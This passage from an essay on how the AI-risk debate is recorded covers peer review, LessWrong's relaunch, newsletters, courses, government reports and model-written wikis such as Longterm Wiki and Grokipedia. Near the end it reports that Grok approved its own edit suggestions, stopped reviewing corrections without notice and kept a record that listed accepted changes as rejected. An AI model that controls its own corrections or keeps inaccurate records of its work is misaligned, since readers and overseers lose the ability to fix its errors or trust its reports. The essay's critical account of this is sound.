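LessWrong's team later said that voting on wiki edits hadn't worked as hoped, and Stafforini told Sempere much the same about the EA Wiki. Voting had seemed a natural way to check wiki pages on a forum because it already worked for posts.

A post is much easier to vote on. Readers have just read it from beginning to end, the button is on the same page, and their votes help determine whether others see it. The author's name is at the top, so the karma also serves as public thanks.

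Someone reading a wiki page usually sees only the current text. To judge an edit, they have to open the page's history and compare two versions. Few people will do that for a change as small as a corrected date. Voting on an edit also doesn't decide which version stays, because a bad edit remains until somebody undoes it. LessWrong now lets readers like a whole page or one of its lenses, which is much closer to voting on a post.

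### Formal peer review

Neither votes nor Wikipedia's rules ensure that an expert will read a new technical argument closely. A popular post may attract excellent criticism while an equally important one with a difficult proof gets none. Academic journals solve this by asking particular people to read a paper, but their editors often don't know the alignment literature.

*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes an attempt to combine the two. ILIAD is a conference on mathematical and conceptual alignment research that about 120 people attended in 2024. The organisers published nine of its papers after peer review. They were pleased with the quality but embarrassed that the process took more than eight months. They had randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

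For the next conference, in 2025, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 for writing a "reviewer abstract", which tells readers what the paper contributes, where it is weak and who should read it. Each paper cost about $850. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict.

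That trial led to the Alignment Journal, whose founders think feedback on forums is "extremely uneven". Their plan works like this:

1. The author submits a paper that is already public as a preprint.
2. An editor chooses reviewers, including people who have nominated themselves.
3. The reviewers discuss the paper with the author in private and stay anonymous while they do so.
4. If the editors accept the paper, it appears with a reviewer abstract and, by default, the reviewers' names.

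An author who can't accept the reviewer abstract can withdraw the paper.

The founders expect to pay between $500 and $2,000 for most reviews. In one version of the scheme, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, or double that for excellent work. The reviewer also gets $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent one that arrived two weeks early and included the abstract would earn $1,500.

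Paying reviewers could help with the shortage of willing ones, but editors might favour their friends, and many government researchers can't accept the money. The Alignment Journal's founders would let reviewers give their payment to charity, although they admit that this is a much weaker incentive. In the journal's first announcement, they warned that the project could fail by becoming a "status-chasing bottleneck" or by wasting researchers' time.

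In 2026 the Alignment Journal began inviting selected papers, with plans to open submissions to everyone in October. The editors ask whether a paper is correct, whether it improves people's understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They welcome negative results, such as refutations of published work.

The editorial board only partly addresses the complaint that insiders judge insiders. LessWrong's organisers praised one senior editor, Vanessa Kosoy, as the mainstay of their latest Review. Others have long careers in academia, including Benjamin Van Roy at Stanford and Andrew Saxe at University College London. The journal also plans to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, who would be more likely to notice when a paper repeats what is already known in their own field.

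Much of the wider argument about AI risk will still need other reviewers. The editors are unlikely to consider papers on AI governance or AI's effects on society for now, and they will reject position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research in economics and policy, might cover some of this work. Its *Team Discussion* (2026) asks whether to take on more technical AI safety research, and whether to still evaluate an October 2025 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord used slopes estimated from charts with missing figures to argue that one way of training AI models was near its effective limit. A themed week on the EA Forum made the essay better known in February 2026, so many people would have read it before any formal evaluation.

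## Formats that carried the debate: posts, reports, dialogues, courses

Toby Ord's essay reached its readers before any formal evaluation, which is normal in the debate about AI risk. People publish posts, reports and books under their own names, or argue with each other and publish the exchange. By the time someone adds an argument to an argument map or wiki, if anyone does, most of the people who care about it have already read it elsewhere.

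### LessWrong's relaunch

LessWrong is the closest comparison to Arbital, because both sites tried to win over the same community in the same years. By 2015, activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum's page about the site. Yudkowsky had turned to writing fan fiction around 2013, and Scott Alexander was posting mostly on his own blog. The site ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code from 2008, and nobody had the time, money and authority to fix it. Oliver Habryka, who later led the rebuilding, put it off for months because he vaguely expected Arbital to solve the same problems.

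Habryka's team began with $90,000 in donations, less than a third of what investors had put into Arbital. Eric Rogstad, who left Arbital that year, gave $10,000 of it and helped plan the new site's software. A user known as Vaniver had the final say over the site, so the team avoided the shared control that had slowed Arbital.

Writers had to do little extra work to use the new site. Under the launch plan, a post appeared first on its author's own page, which worked like a personal blog, and the author's followers saw it there. A moderator or a user with enough karma could then promote it to the front page. The author didn't have to list requisites, write a second version for mathematicians or match someone else's explanation. Andreev had reached the same idea. In *Arbital postmortem*, he concludes that people are willing to do "what they are already doing", and gives blogging as his example.

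The open beta began on 20 September 2017. Users with at least 1,000 karma were to vote on the new design afterwards, and *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* warns that the team would probably turn LessWrong into an archive if the vote failed. To attract readers, the team asked Yudkowsky to publish his book *Inadequate Equilibria* on the site, chapter by chapter. LessWrong also had years of old posts and thousands of old accounts, so it did not face the same start-up problem as Arbital.

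In 2019, a member of the LessWrong team analysed the results in *Data analysis of LW*. The table compares the old site with the new one.

| Measure | Old LessWrong | After the relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| People posting each month | Historical level | About 75% of that level |
| Median length of a post | About 500 words | About 1,000 words |
| Days a month the median user visited | 4–5 (up to 2014) | 2–3 |
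| New users still returning after three months | About 20% | About 5% |

The analyst had little confidence in the last row, which came from a quick look at the data. More new users were voting and reading each month than at any time in the old site's history, but about as many people left as arrived, so the site wasn't growing.

Comments never recovered to anywhere near their old level. The analyst suspected that people had once used LessWrong partly for the casual conversation they now had on Facebook. One long-time member, writing before the launch, blamed the loss of people who were insightful, a bit lazy, and happy to argue for fun. The relaunch helped publishing much more than debate. Arbital's team had wanted people to have each argument once, in one place, but the new LessWrong led them to write longer essays with shorter discussions underneath.

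Traffic to LessWrong grew later. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that now runs the site, reports that almost twice as many people visited that year as in previous years, and that they viewed about 65% more pages. The site's design can't explain all of this growth, because public interest in AI had also risen sharply and language models were sending the site hundreds or thousands of visitors a day.

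The appeal also describes an experiment with deadlines. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to spend a month at Lightcone's campus in Berkeley, where they had to publish a blog post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong that month, and 11 of the 20 with the most karma. About 5% of their posts reached the top 20, compared with under 2% of everyone else's. Some of the difference must come from who applied, since the organisers describe them as already great writers. Still, these writers paid to work to a deadline alongside others, while Arbital couldn't get people to write for free.

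Blogging is cheap for writers, but running the site is expensive. LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure's other projects, excluding the campus, used about $1.7 million of donations in 2025. Habryka expected to close Lightcone if it raised less than $1.4 million for the following year, though he promised to find a home for LessWrong's content. By June 2026, Lightcone's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 of a $2 million goal.

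The comparison with Arbital supports Andreev's conclusion about habits, because the two projects had similar users and LessWrong started with less money. But LessWrong also had other advantages, including an archive, a famous name and, for eight years now, a paid team. The relaunched site pleasantly surprised Andreev, and he counted it as some evidence against his gloomier view of the community. He still thought most people would not do the extra work of building detailed models with explicit claims, especially if their names weren't attached.

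The relaunch also fits poorly with one of Benjamin Mako Hill's explanations of Wikipedia's success, that its founders didn't waste time building software. A commenter on Andreev's postmortem asked whether LessWrong really needed to write its own forum from scratch. The team wrote one anyway, and it worked well enough that others adopted the code. Lightcone Infrastructure lists the EA Forum, the Progress Forum and a forum for Sam Harris's meditation app among its users. Building software seems much less risky for a project that already has people waiting to use it.

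### Tag pages

A tag page takes even less work to create than a post. Someone tags a post with a label such as "instrumental convergence", and the post appears in a list under that label. Anyone can later add a few sentences defining the term.

According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, readers can reach a tag page from a list of all the site's concepts or by clicking a tag on the post they are reading. They can also tell the site to show them more or less of a topic, which gives them a reason to care about tags even if they never open a tag page.

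When LessWrong's team wrote the FAQ, they were still working out what tag pages should be, and thought the system might grow to explain concepts too. So the lists of posts came before the explanations. That order probably matters a lot, because a tag page with no text still helps a reader find ten posts on a subject, while an Arbital page was useless until somebody had spent hours writing it.

Volunteers do some of the upkeep. LessWrong gave them a dashboard where they can flag pages that need work and go through them one by one. They also spent dozens of hours cleaning up more than 500 pages from the site's old wiki.

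A tag page is still mostly a reading list. If twenty posts disagree about whether AI systems will resist shutdown, the page collects them, but the reader has to work out who was right.

### Series, reports and a bestseller

Long texts take the most work to write, and may need months or years, but a writer can break them into posts. Yudkowsky wrote his best-known essays on rationality almost daily for long stretches while readers commented, and he and his editors later turned them into a book. The relaunched LessWrong let any user arrange posts, including other people's, into an ordered series. The site tracked how much of a series each person had read and gave them a small badge for finishing.

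Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI was more academic, and his employer paid for the time he spent on it. Both kinds of text give the reader a single path through the argument. Arbital needed software to work out such a path, but an author who controls the whole text only has to keep track of what earlier chapters said.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years of AI development that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, probably has the largest readership figures of any work in this debate. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, it had been viewed more than 9 million times by that December, and the US vice president had read it. Arbital, at its peak of 200 readers a day, would have needed more than 120 years to reach 9 million. Lightcone also estimates that about 100 million people read or watched something based on the scenario, but this is a rough guess, and Lightcone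 built the website and gives itself 30% of the credit.

These numbers count views, and many visitors surely left after a paragraph. The subject had also become front-page news since Arbital closed. Even so, no map or wiki on AI risk has come close to these numbers. Some of the appeal must come from the story, in which events happen in order to particular people and companies. As with a wiki page, popularity doesn't show that the forecast is accurate. Lightcone itself thinks it puts events too early and has many other disagreements with it. Lightcone's donation page mentions a sequel that was close to release.

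*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a *New York Times* bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares, has a companion reference site. The book is short for its subject, so Yudkowsky and Soares moved many of their answers to objections online, and the end of each chapter directs readers to the matching material.

This neatly solves a problem that Arbital and AISafety.info both had, which was not knowing what a reader had already read. Someone who has just finished a chapter on why AI systems might want things has a question in mind, and the authors can roughly predict it. The supplement's pages don't have to make sense to someone who arrives from a search engine, although many do. The authors could also put the awkward or technical objections online without slowing down the book.

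The weakness is that one side wrote all the answers. Yudkowsky and Soares are defending a book, whereas AISafety.info's editors try to represent every major position. Lightcone considers the online answers some of the best available on common questions about AI risk, but it helped build the site. The book's sales also don't measure how many people followed the links.

### Exchanges with a mediator

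A written debate between two busy people tends to stop before they find out what they disagree about. A mediator can keep them talking and then write up the discussion. In his postmortem, Andreev complains that people very rarely summarise debates for the public. In early 2018, the best recent exception he could think of was researcher Jessica Taylor's write-up of a discussion she had mediated between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

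In 2021, MIRI tried a more ambitious format, a series of long conversations between Yudkowsky and people who thought he was too pessimistic or too confident, including Christiano and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They talked mostly by text chat, and Soares moderated some of the sessions. MIRI began publishing the conversations that November, largely as transcripts, and added other researchers' comments and further discussions as the series went on.

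Such exchanges are easy for the participants, who argue as they normally would and don't need to learn a notation. The mediator's job is harder, because they need the trust of both sides and have to understand the subject well enough to notice when the two sides are talking past each other.

Thorstad's objection about shutdown requests had three possible targets on the map. A mediator, unlike a mapmaker, could have asked him which one he meant. He might have said "all of them", or his answer might have shown that he understood "goal" differently from the person he was criticising, in which case the map needed a different statement altogether.

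A mediator can also use reasons that don't fit in a node. If a researcher distrusts the shutdown argument because similar theories have failed before, the mediator can ask which ones and how often. Even if the reply is vague, readers learn that the disagreement depends on how much weight theory deserves.

A write-up like Taylor's is quick to read, but readers have to trust the mediator's account of what mattered. With a transcript like MIRI's, readers can check exactly what each person said, including the false starts, but it may take hours to read. MIRI's series therefore left much of the distillation to others.

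Some dialogues took less work to produce. Ben Pace, who helped run the relaunched LessWrong, republished a Facebook discussion between Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong and others as a post so that people could find it again. Carlsmith and Soares published their exchange about Carlsmith's report without a mediator. Mediated dialogues remain rare because few people can mediate at this level, and most of them have their own research to do.

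### The Alignment Newsletter

On 9 April 2018, Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, sent the first issue of a newsletter to himself and one test recipient. Each issue summarised new research on AI alignment and added Shah's opinions. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers, and in *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* Shah called it "the thing for which I'm best known".

The newsletter soon had more support than most projects in this field. *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), an announcement from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), reports that the newsletter had eight active writers, a formal application process and someone else to handle publishing. All contributors could choose to be paid.

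The readership figures come from Shah's *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective* (2021). They are unusually good data because an email service counts who opens a message and who clicks on a link.

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened a typical issue | Just over 50% | 39% |
| People who opened it | About 450 | About 950 |
| Share who clicked a link | 10–15% | 4% |

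The number of readers doubled, but the number who went on to an original paper hardly changed. In the first year, 10–15% of 889 subscribers clicked through, or 89 to 133 people, compared with 4% of 2,443 later, or 98 people. Shah wasn't worried, because fewer clicks would be expected if his summaries were explaining papers well. At first, many of them were what he calls advertisements, which give a paper's findings so that readers can decide whether to open it. Over time he wrote more explanations, which also give the main ideas behind the result so that readers don't need the paper.

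The newsletter also unintentionally produced a reference work. Shah kept every summary in a public spreadsheet. He advised busy readers to ignore the weekly email and search the spreadsheet whenever they came across an interesting paper, and he used it that way himself. Unlike wiki contributors, the newsletter's writers had a weekly issue that gave them a reason to finish each entry.

By 2021, more than half of the nine people who could contribute had stopped, and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah was again writing most of the newsletter. He thought the recruits had done well and that he could have kept the arrangement going by finding new ones every so often. He chose not to, because the newsletter had changed. As his views settled, he became pickier about what researchers needed to know, and he selected papers partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He warned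 readers that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field.

The *Alignment Newsletter* had more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to its EA Forum wiki page. That July, after a long break, Shah apologised in issue 172, saying he had been busy and was also "a bit tired of writing it". He planned to continue but no longer promised an issue every week. The latest episode of the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, an audio version recorded by Rob Miles, covers the next issue and is dated 21 July 2022. The newsletter therefore seems to have ended without an announcement, after 173 issues in a little over four years.

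A similar service also depended heavily on one person. *Hiatus EA and LW post summaries* explains that a regular digest of EA Forum and LessWrong posts had to pause because its author had taken a new job managing AI governance research. The author's employer planned to look for a replacement and expected a gap of four to six months.

### Courses

Lightcone says that in 2017 it was basically impossible to learn enough about alignment from public material to contribute without spending 200 hours or more, and that by 2020 it took 20 to 30 hours with the best posts on LessWrong. Shah was less generous, saying in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". The explanations existed, but newcomers didn't know which to read or in what order.

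Ngo put together the syllabus for a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit based in London, now runs the courses that grew out of it. Students typically do a set of readings each week, many of them existing posts and papers, and then discuss them in a small group with a facilitator.

A syllabus is a reading path made by hand. Unlike Arbital's computed paths, it is the same for everyone, so students who already know some of the material may be bored. But a course designer needs only one good path, and finds out quickly if it doesn't work because many students get confused by the same paper at once. Each new run of the course is also a scheduled occasion to replace outdated readings, which wiki editors don't have.

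The discussion group matters at least as much as the reading list. Most people who start a public syllabus alone will probably stop before the end. Having to discuss the readings on a set day gives students a reason to finish them. The EA Forum member who compared wiki editing with an exercise class described the same motivation. Course students also have to apply and set time aside, so those who finish were keener from the start than the average website visitor, and it would be unfair to compare the completion rates of courses and websites directly.

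Courses cost money for every student because they take up staff or facilitators' time, and they reach far fewer people than a popular post. They also concentrate influence, since whoever chooses the readings decides which arguments hundreds of newcomers will treat as standard.

### A report for governments

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to the agreed account that the wikis and maps were supposed to provide. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and around a hundred experts contribute. About thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before another summit.

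The report summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them. It doesn't recommend policies. Where experts disagree, it describes the disagreement, as a good Wikipedia article would, but it is written by specialists who can judge the quality of technical papers.

The contributors had reasons to finish that wiki volunteers don't have. Their names are on the report, the secretariat has public funding, and ministers expect a document by a set date. Bengio's reputation also helped bring in people who would never have edited an anonymous page. But the text starts to go out of date as soon as it appears, and Bengio's team published two shorter updates in autumn 2025 because a year had become too long to wait.

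A report like this needs broad agreement among its contributors, so it is poorly suited to introducing bold new arguments about shutdown or power-seeking. Those arguments still start in posts and papers, and the report can summarise them only once enough research exists. It therefore complements the forums more than it competes with them.

### What the formats have in common

Posts, reports, dialogues, and courses each have at least three of five advantages: a named author, a habit people already had, an existing audience, a deadline, and funding.

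| Format | Named author | Existing habit | Audience at the start | Deadline | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong posts | Yes | Blogging | Yes | Rarely | For the site's staff |
| Books and long reports | Yes | Reading books and articles | Sometimes | Often | Usually |
| Mediated exchanges | Yes | Arguing in chat | Yes | No | Often an employer |
| Alignment Newsletter | Yes | Reading email | No | Weekly | From 2019 |
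| BlueDot courses | Yes, for each reading | Taking a class | Applicants | Weekly | Grants |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes | Reading official reports | Governments | Summits | Governments |

These five features don't guarantee that a project will succeed. The Alignment Newsletter had all of them by 2019, and it still stopped. Money didn't keep most of the contributors writing, and the audience was still growing when Shah lost interest. The features helped to get 173 issues written, far more than most wikis in the field managed, but they didn't replace Shah, whose judgement readers had signed up for. In principle, a wiki can outlast its founder more easily than a newsletter of one man's opinions can.

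The old LessWrong is another awkward case, because it declined despite having named authors, a blogging habit and a large audience. The relaunched site used much the same format. The clearest differences were that somebody was in charge and that donors paid people to work on it full time. This suggests that the format gets a project started, but maintaining it depends on an organisation. The newsletter's history fits this too.

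Wikipedia succeeded without bylines, deadlines, pay or an initial audience. A project about AI risk has far fewer potential writers, so it probably needs those incentives more.

### What these formats do badly

Posts accumulate without being combined into an agreed account. Habryka saw this as the main problem when he planned the relaunch. He compared the community to a version of physics with no journals, no textbook publishers and a single textbook about ten years old. The Review now selects each year's best posts, but nobody has the job of merging them, and two prize-winning posts can contradict each other for years.

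Old objections therefore keep coming back. The dispute over multiplying the probabilities of several stages, for example, was still going in 2025, nine years after Yudkowsky named the fallacy. Each round added something, but a reader who wants to follow the whole dispute has to piece it together from posts spread over those nine years.

Volume makes this worse. Habryka spends about two hours a day reading LessWrong, and by 2025 even he found that the site's list of recent discussions didn't show him what he wanted. His team replaced it with a feed based on predictions of what each reader will like. He isn't satisfied with the feed either, because it shows him too many old posts and too little current discussion.

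Named authors also distort the debate. Shah told his readers that his choice of papers reflected his views, but few writers are that careful. If a popular author makes an argument well, that version may become the standard one, while a better version by an unknown writer goes unread.

The comparison also suffers from survivorship bias. LessWrong, *AI 2027* and BlueDot are easy to study because they lasted or became famous. Andreev searched for dead knowledge platforms, but nobody seems to have done the same for abandoned blogs, newsletters and reading groups, and there must be a great many. A blog costs almost nothing to start, so thousands can fail unnoticed, while a failed platform has usually used up several years and somebody's savings. An individual blog may be no more likely to succeed than an argument map, and may well be less likely, but so many people tried blogging that some blogs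 succeeded.

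## Pages and maps written by machines

With a language model, starting a wiki page takes almost as little work as starting a blog. Arbital's writers needed about ten hours to write a good explanation, and most of the people Andreev approached never wrote one. A model will write without a byline, deadline or thanks, and it will fill in the summaries and links that volunteers found tedious. If a shortage of writers was the main reason these projects struggled, a model-written wiki should do much better.

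### Longterm Wiki

Ozzie Gooen, a programmer who has long built tools for forecasting and estimation, is trying this with Longterm Wiki, which is written entirely by language models. It covers the implications of AI and the organisations and ideas of the effective altruism movement. Gooen relies mainly on Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that lets its model Claude work through long tasks on a set of files. He takes requests for new pages.

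A basic page costs about $3 to $6, and a better one $10 to $30. At the EA Wiki's 79 cents a word, $6 would have paid for about eight words. Longterm Wiki had 676 pages by June 2026. Even if every page had cost $30, the total would have been about $20,000, less than half of what the EA Wiki received in grants. That total excludes Gooen's own time.

The wiki's pages are grouped into nested topics. Its page about itself, for example, is under "responses" and then "epistemic tools". Every page has an importance rating, and many include diagrams, numerical models, percentages and letter grades. Gooen warns that a percentage or grade without a citation may well be Claude's guess. He also describes the wiki as somewhat opinionated, because it tries to represent roughly what a median longtermist thinks.

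A reader who sees "30%" beside a forecast therefore can't tell whether it came from a survey, a named researcher or Claude. Carlsmith's 5% was also a guess, but he gave reasons for each premise, Soares could argue with him, and he later raised his estimate in public. An uncited figure on Longterm Wiki is poor evidence about AI risk, though it does indicate what Claude produces when asked for a number. Claude's idea of a median longtermist may also differ from what a survey would find.

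Upkeep has been a problem even here. In June 2026, the wiki's page on earlier projects of this kind was labelled 335 days overdue for revision. Money is unlikely to be the reason, since a new version would presumably have cost no more than $30, but somebody still has to start the job and read what has changed. If a careful check takes two hours a page, checking all 676 pages once would take 1,352 hours, about as long as the EA Wiki's paid editor worked in a year.

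Gooen calls the wiki early and experimental, and warns readers to expect inconsistent terms and pages that move. Moving a page can break other people's links to it.

### How software extracts an argument

Language models could also do the formalising work that put people off argument maps. They would have to find the claims in a text, match passages that make the same claim, and label which claims support or attack others.

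Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, split this work into a series of prompts:

1. The model lists the claims in the text.
2. It merges claims that repeat each other and rewords each one so that it makes sense alone.
3. It picks the main conclusion and looks for claims that support or attack it, then for claims that support or attack those, and so on.
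4. It adds unstated premises.
5. It separates objections to a claim from objections to an inference, as Pollock did with the red lamp.

One example is an argument that a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would drop out and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The system added the unstated assumption that the teacher has to do what the board wants, so software can sometimes fill the kind of gap that a human mapper has to notice.

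Pirozelli and colleagues compared the system's maps with the diagrams in a textbook on analysing arguments. The system identified the right main conclusion 92.5% of the time and got 80.6% of the links right. But the 42 arguments averaged only 332 characters, which is two or three sentences. The score for links also left out any argument in which the system's map and the textbook's diagram shared fewer than two claims.

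The system did much worse on two standard test collections, one of short medical abstracts and one of much longer student essays. The table gives its scores, from 0 to 100, for finding which claims are linked. A high score means a system found most of the links and reported few false ones.

| Texts | New system, finding the claims itself | New system, given the correct claims | Specialised system from 2022, finding the claims itself |
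|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of medical trials | 20.8 | 51.5 | 39.7 |
| Student essays | 0.4 | 22.9 | 55.7 |

The 0.4 understates how well the system did. A claim counted only if it began and ended exactly where the human annotators had marked it, and one misplaced boundary made every link to that claim count as wrong. But even when given the correct claims, the system did less than half as well on the essays as the older program.

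The maps also varied considerably from one run to the next. If someone rebuilt a map every month to keep it current, readers would struggle to tell whether an arrow had moved by chance or because the debate had changed.

Forum arguments are harder still. *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a BBC debate programme, a mystery game and Reddit threads about the 2016 US presidential debates. On the Reddit threads, 41% of the links the best version drew were right, and it found 17% of the links people had marked. An average thread had about eight links, so at these rates the model would draw three or four and get one or two right.

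Models could usually tell support from attack once they had paired the right two remarks, but they had more trouble working out which remarks belonged together. In one thread, "You are wrong" was a reply to "he's killing it", which is clear only from the rest of the conversation.

Those models were small and date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest model Pirozelli and colleagues used was GPT-5. Today's leading models would probably score higher.

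Language models already do some parts of the job well. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) tested three of them on finding claims in 294 sentences from academic papers. All but two of the 113 real claims were found by at least one model, so a majority vote among the three was fairly reliable. Relying on a single model was riskier, since one found 76% of the claims in the results and later sections but only 42% of those in abstracts and conclusions, where researchers put their main findings.

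Machines can also identify how two claims are related fairly well if people have marked the claims beforehand. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) reports scores of 79 and 81 out of 100 for deciding whether one claim in a short text supports another, attacks it or does neither.

Without such help, models can be misled by similar wording. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) describes a test in which researchers simply asked a model to label the links in a set of debates. Almost 18% of the attacks the model reported were between two arguments by the same person. People seldom attack their own arguments, so most of these were probably mistakes. The share fell to about 7% when the software accepted a link only if the model's confidence in it exceeded its combined confidence in the alternatives.

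Models have also been poor at detecting when a claim needs rewording, as "almost any goal" did in the shutdown argument. Three openly available models tested in *ArgBench* (2026) scored at most 48 out of 100 on this task, though the best score for identifying an argument's warrant was 91.

Joyce is much more optimistic. She recalls people telling her that automating the Society Library's work was an insane idea. Its generated maps are now ten times the size of the hand-made one about Diablo Canyon. A map that large would have nearly 60,000 items. Spending one minute on each would take almost 1,000 hours, and a minute isn't long enough to read a source. Joyce gives no error rate for the new maps. They include a history of changes to each item, which should help people trace a mistake once they have found it. If language models can eventually do the whole job "reliably and auditably" on their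 own, she will consider the organisation's mission accomplished.

### Who can correct a mistake

The largest experiment with machine-written pages is Grokipedia, a general encyclopedia written by Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, many of them based on Wikipedia's, and had more than 6 million by August 2026 (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*). Volunteers took almost 25 years to bring the English Wikipedia to about 7 million.

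Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word article (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). Length explains only part of the difference, since the Wikipedia article would have had four errors at Grokipedia's rate. Grok seems to have invented only seven of the 32. A second Grokipedia article combined Adair's career with that of a baseball player of the same name. Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grok's ability to find obscure details, and he points out that Wikipedia's article contains no criticism of his work.

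Other mistakes come from bad sources. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes a Grokipedia entry that repeated a source's false claim that DiResta's team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. Readers also have less to check Grok's text against. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports that, across 200 core topics, Grokipedia cited fewer sources per thousand words than Wikipedia, and a smaller share of its sources were academic in 88% of the paired articles.

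Wikipedia's readers can usually fix a mistake themselves, but on Grokipedia a reader highlights the passage and suggests a change, and Grok decides whether to make it. At first this took about three minutes. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok itself was soon making more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

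Grok stopped deciding on suggestions around 24 April 2026, and xAI gave no explanation. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting in the pages DiResta and Robertson examined, and they found no sign that any article had changed in three months. Several readers had asked Grok to add that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public, but the article still didn't mention it. The public record of earlier decisions was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, it listed some accepted changes as rejected, although the new text was still in the articles. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok began processing suggestions again in late September.

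Like the EA Wiki, Grokipedia depended on a few enthusiasts. Thirteen people had made almost 43% of the human suggestions, nearly 40,000 in all. They were willing to keep working during the freeze, but only the program could change an article.

Wikipedia's editors have instead restricted machine-written text. On 24 November 2025, they adopted a guideline that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It didn't cover additions to existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder. In March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors, they replaced it with a rule that bans generated text in existing articles as well as new ones (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use a model to translate articles or to suggest small improvements to their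 own writing. German Wikipedia had adopted a similar ban in February, with almost two-thirds of voters in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

English Wikipedia's editors said they banned generated text because it often breaks the site's content rules. They were also short of time. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about machine-written text were overwhelming them. Someone can generate an article in a minute, but a volunteer may need an evening to check its sources. The ban probably excludes some good articles, but it keeps the amount of new text closer to what the editors can check.

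A reader who checks every fact in an article may still miss a slant that runs through the whole site, because finding it requires comparing many articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half the Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians' biographies further left and the most conservative ones' further right, which describes the pattern better than a bias towards one party does.

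Longterm Wiki might have a similar pattern in how it describes optimists and pessimists about AI, but someone would have to compare hundreds of pages to find out. It also has pages about Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Readers should be careful with those pages for much the same reason that Wikipedia doesn't let Adair edit the article about himself.

### Asking a chatbot instead

A reader with a question about AI risk may not need a reference page, because a chatbot can do much of what Arbital's reading paths were for. Ana could tell it that she has never studied probability, and Ben that he only needs to learn about odds, and each would get a suitable explanation. Ben could also ask about any sentence that confused him. Writers don't have to list requisites, write a second lens or guess what readers will ask.

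People are already making this switch. *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future* (Gildersleve, 2025) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation blames chatbots and AI search summaries for a fall in human visits. Wikipedia finds its donors and editors among its visitors, so having fewer of them could eventually lower the quality of the text that the chatbots rely on.

*Wikipedia, but written by AIs*, a LessWrong post from before Grokipedia's launch, argues for showing every reader the same page, so the model can't adjust its answer to please each person. If the page is misleading, it misleads everyone in the same way and in public. Generating one article for hundreds of readers should also be cheaper than answering each separately. The post suggests letting several companies' models vote on each other's changes and recording any dissent next to the agreed text.

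One commenter replied that a model could just as easily write pages that flatter the average reader. A slightly different prompt might also have produced a page with the opposite conclusion, and readers would never know. That seems right. A generated page is no more likely to be true than a chatbot's answer from the same model.

A fixed page has an advantage after publication because one reader's correction can reach every later reader. Suppose a thousand people read a false sentence about the shutdown experiments and ten of them notice. On a wiki with working corrections, the first of the ten can fix it for everyone who comes later. In a thousand private chats, each of the ten corrects only their own chat, and the other 990 people keep the mistake.

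A shared text also makes it easier to argue. Carlsmith and Soares could find out where they differed because they put numbers on the same premises. If each had asked a chatbot to summarise the case for AI risk, they might first have had to work out that they had read different summaries.

These benefits depend on people reading the pages and on someone acting on their complaints. DiResta and Robertson found that millions of Grokipedia's minor pages get no visits. A mistake on one of those pages could remain for years, so on an obscure subject a fixed page has little advantage over a chatbot.

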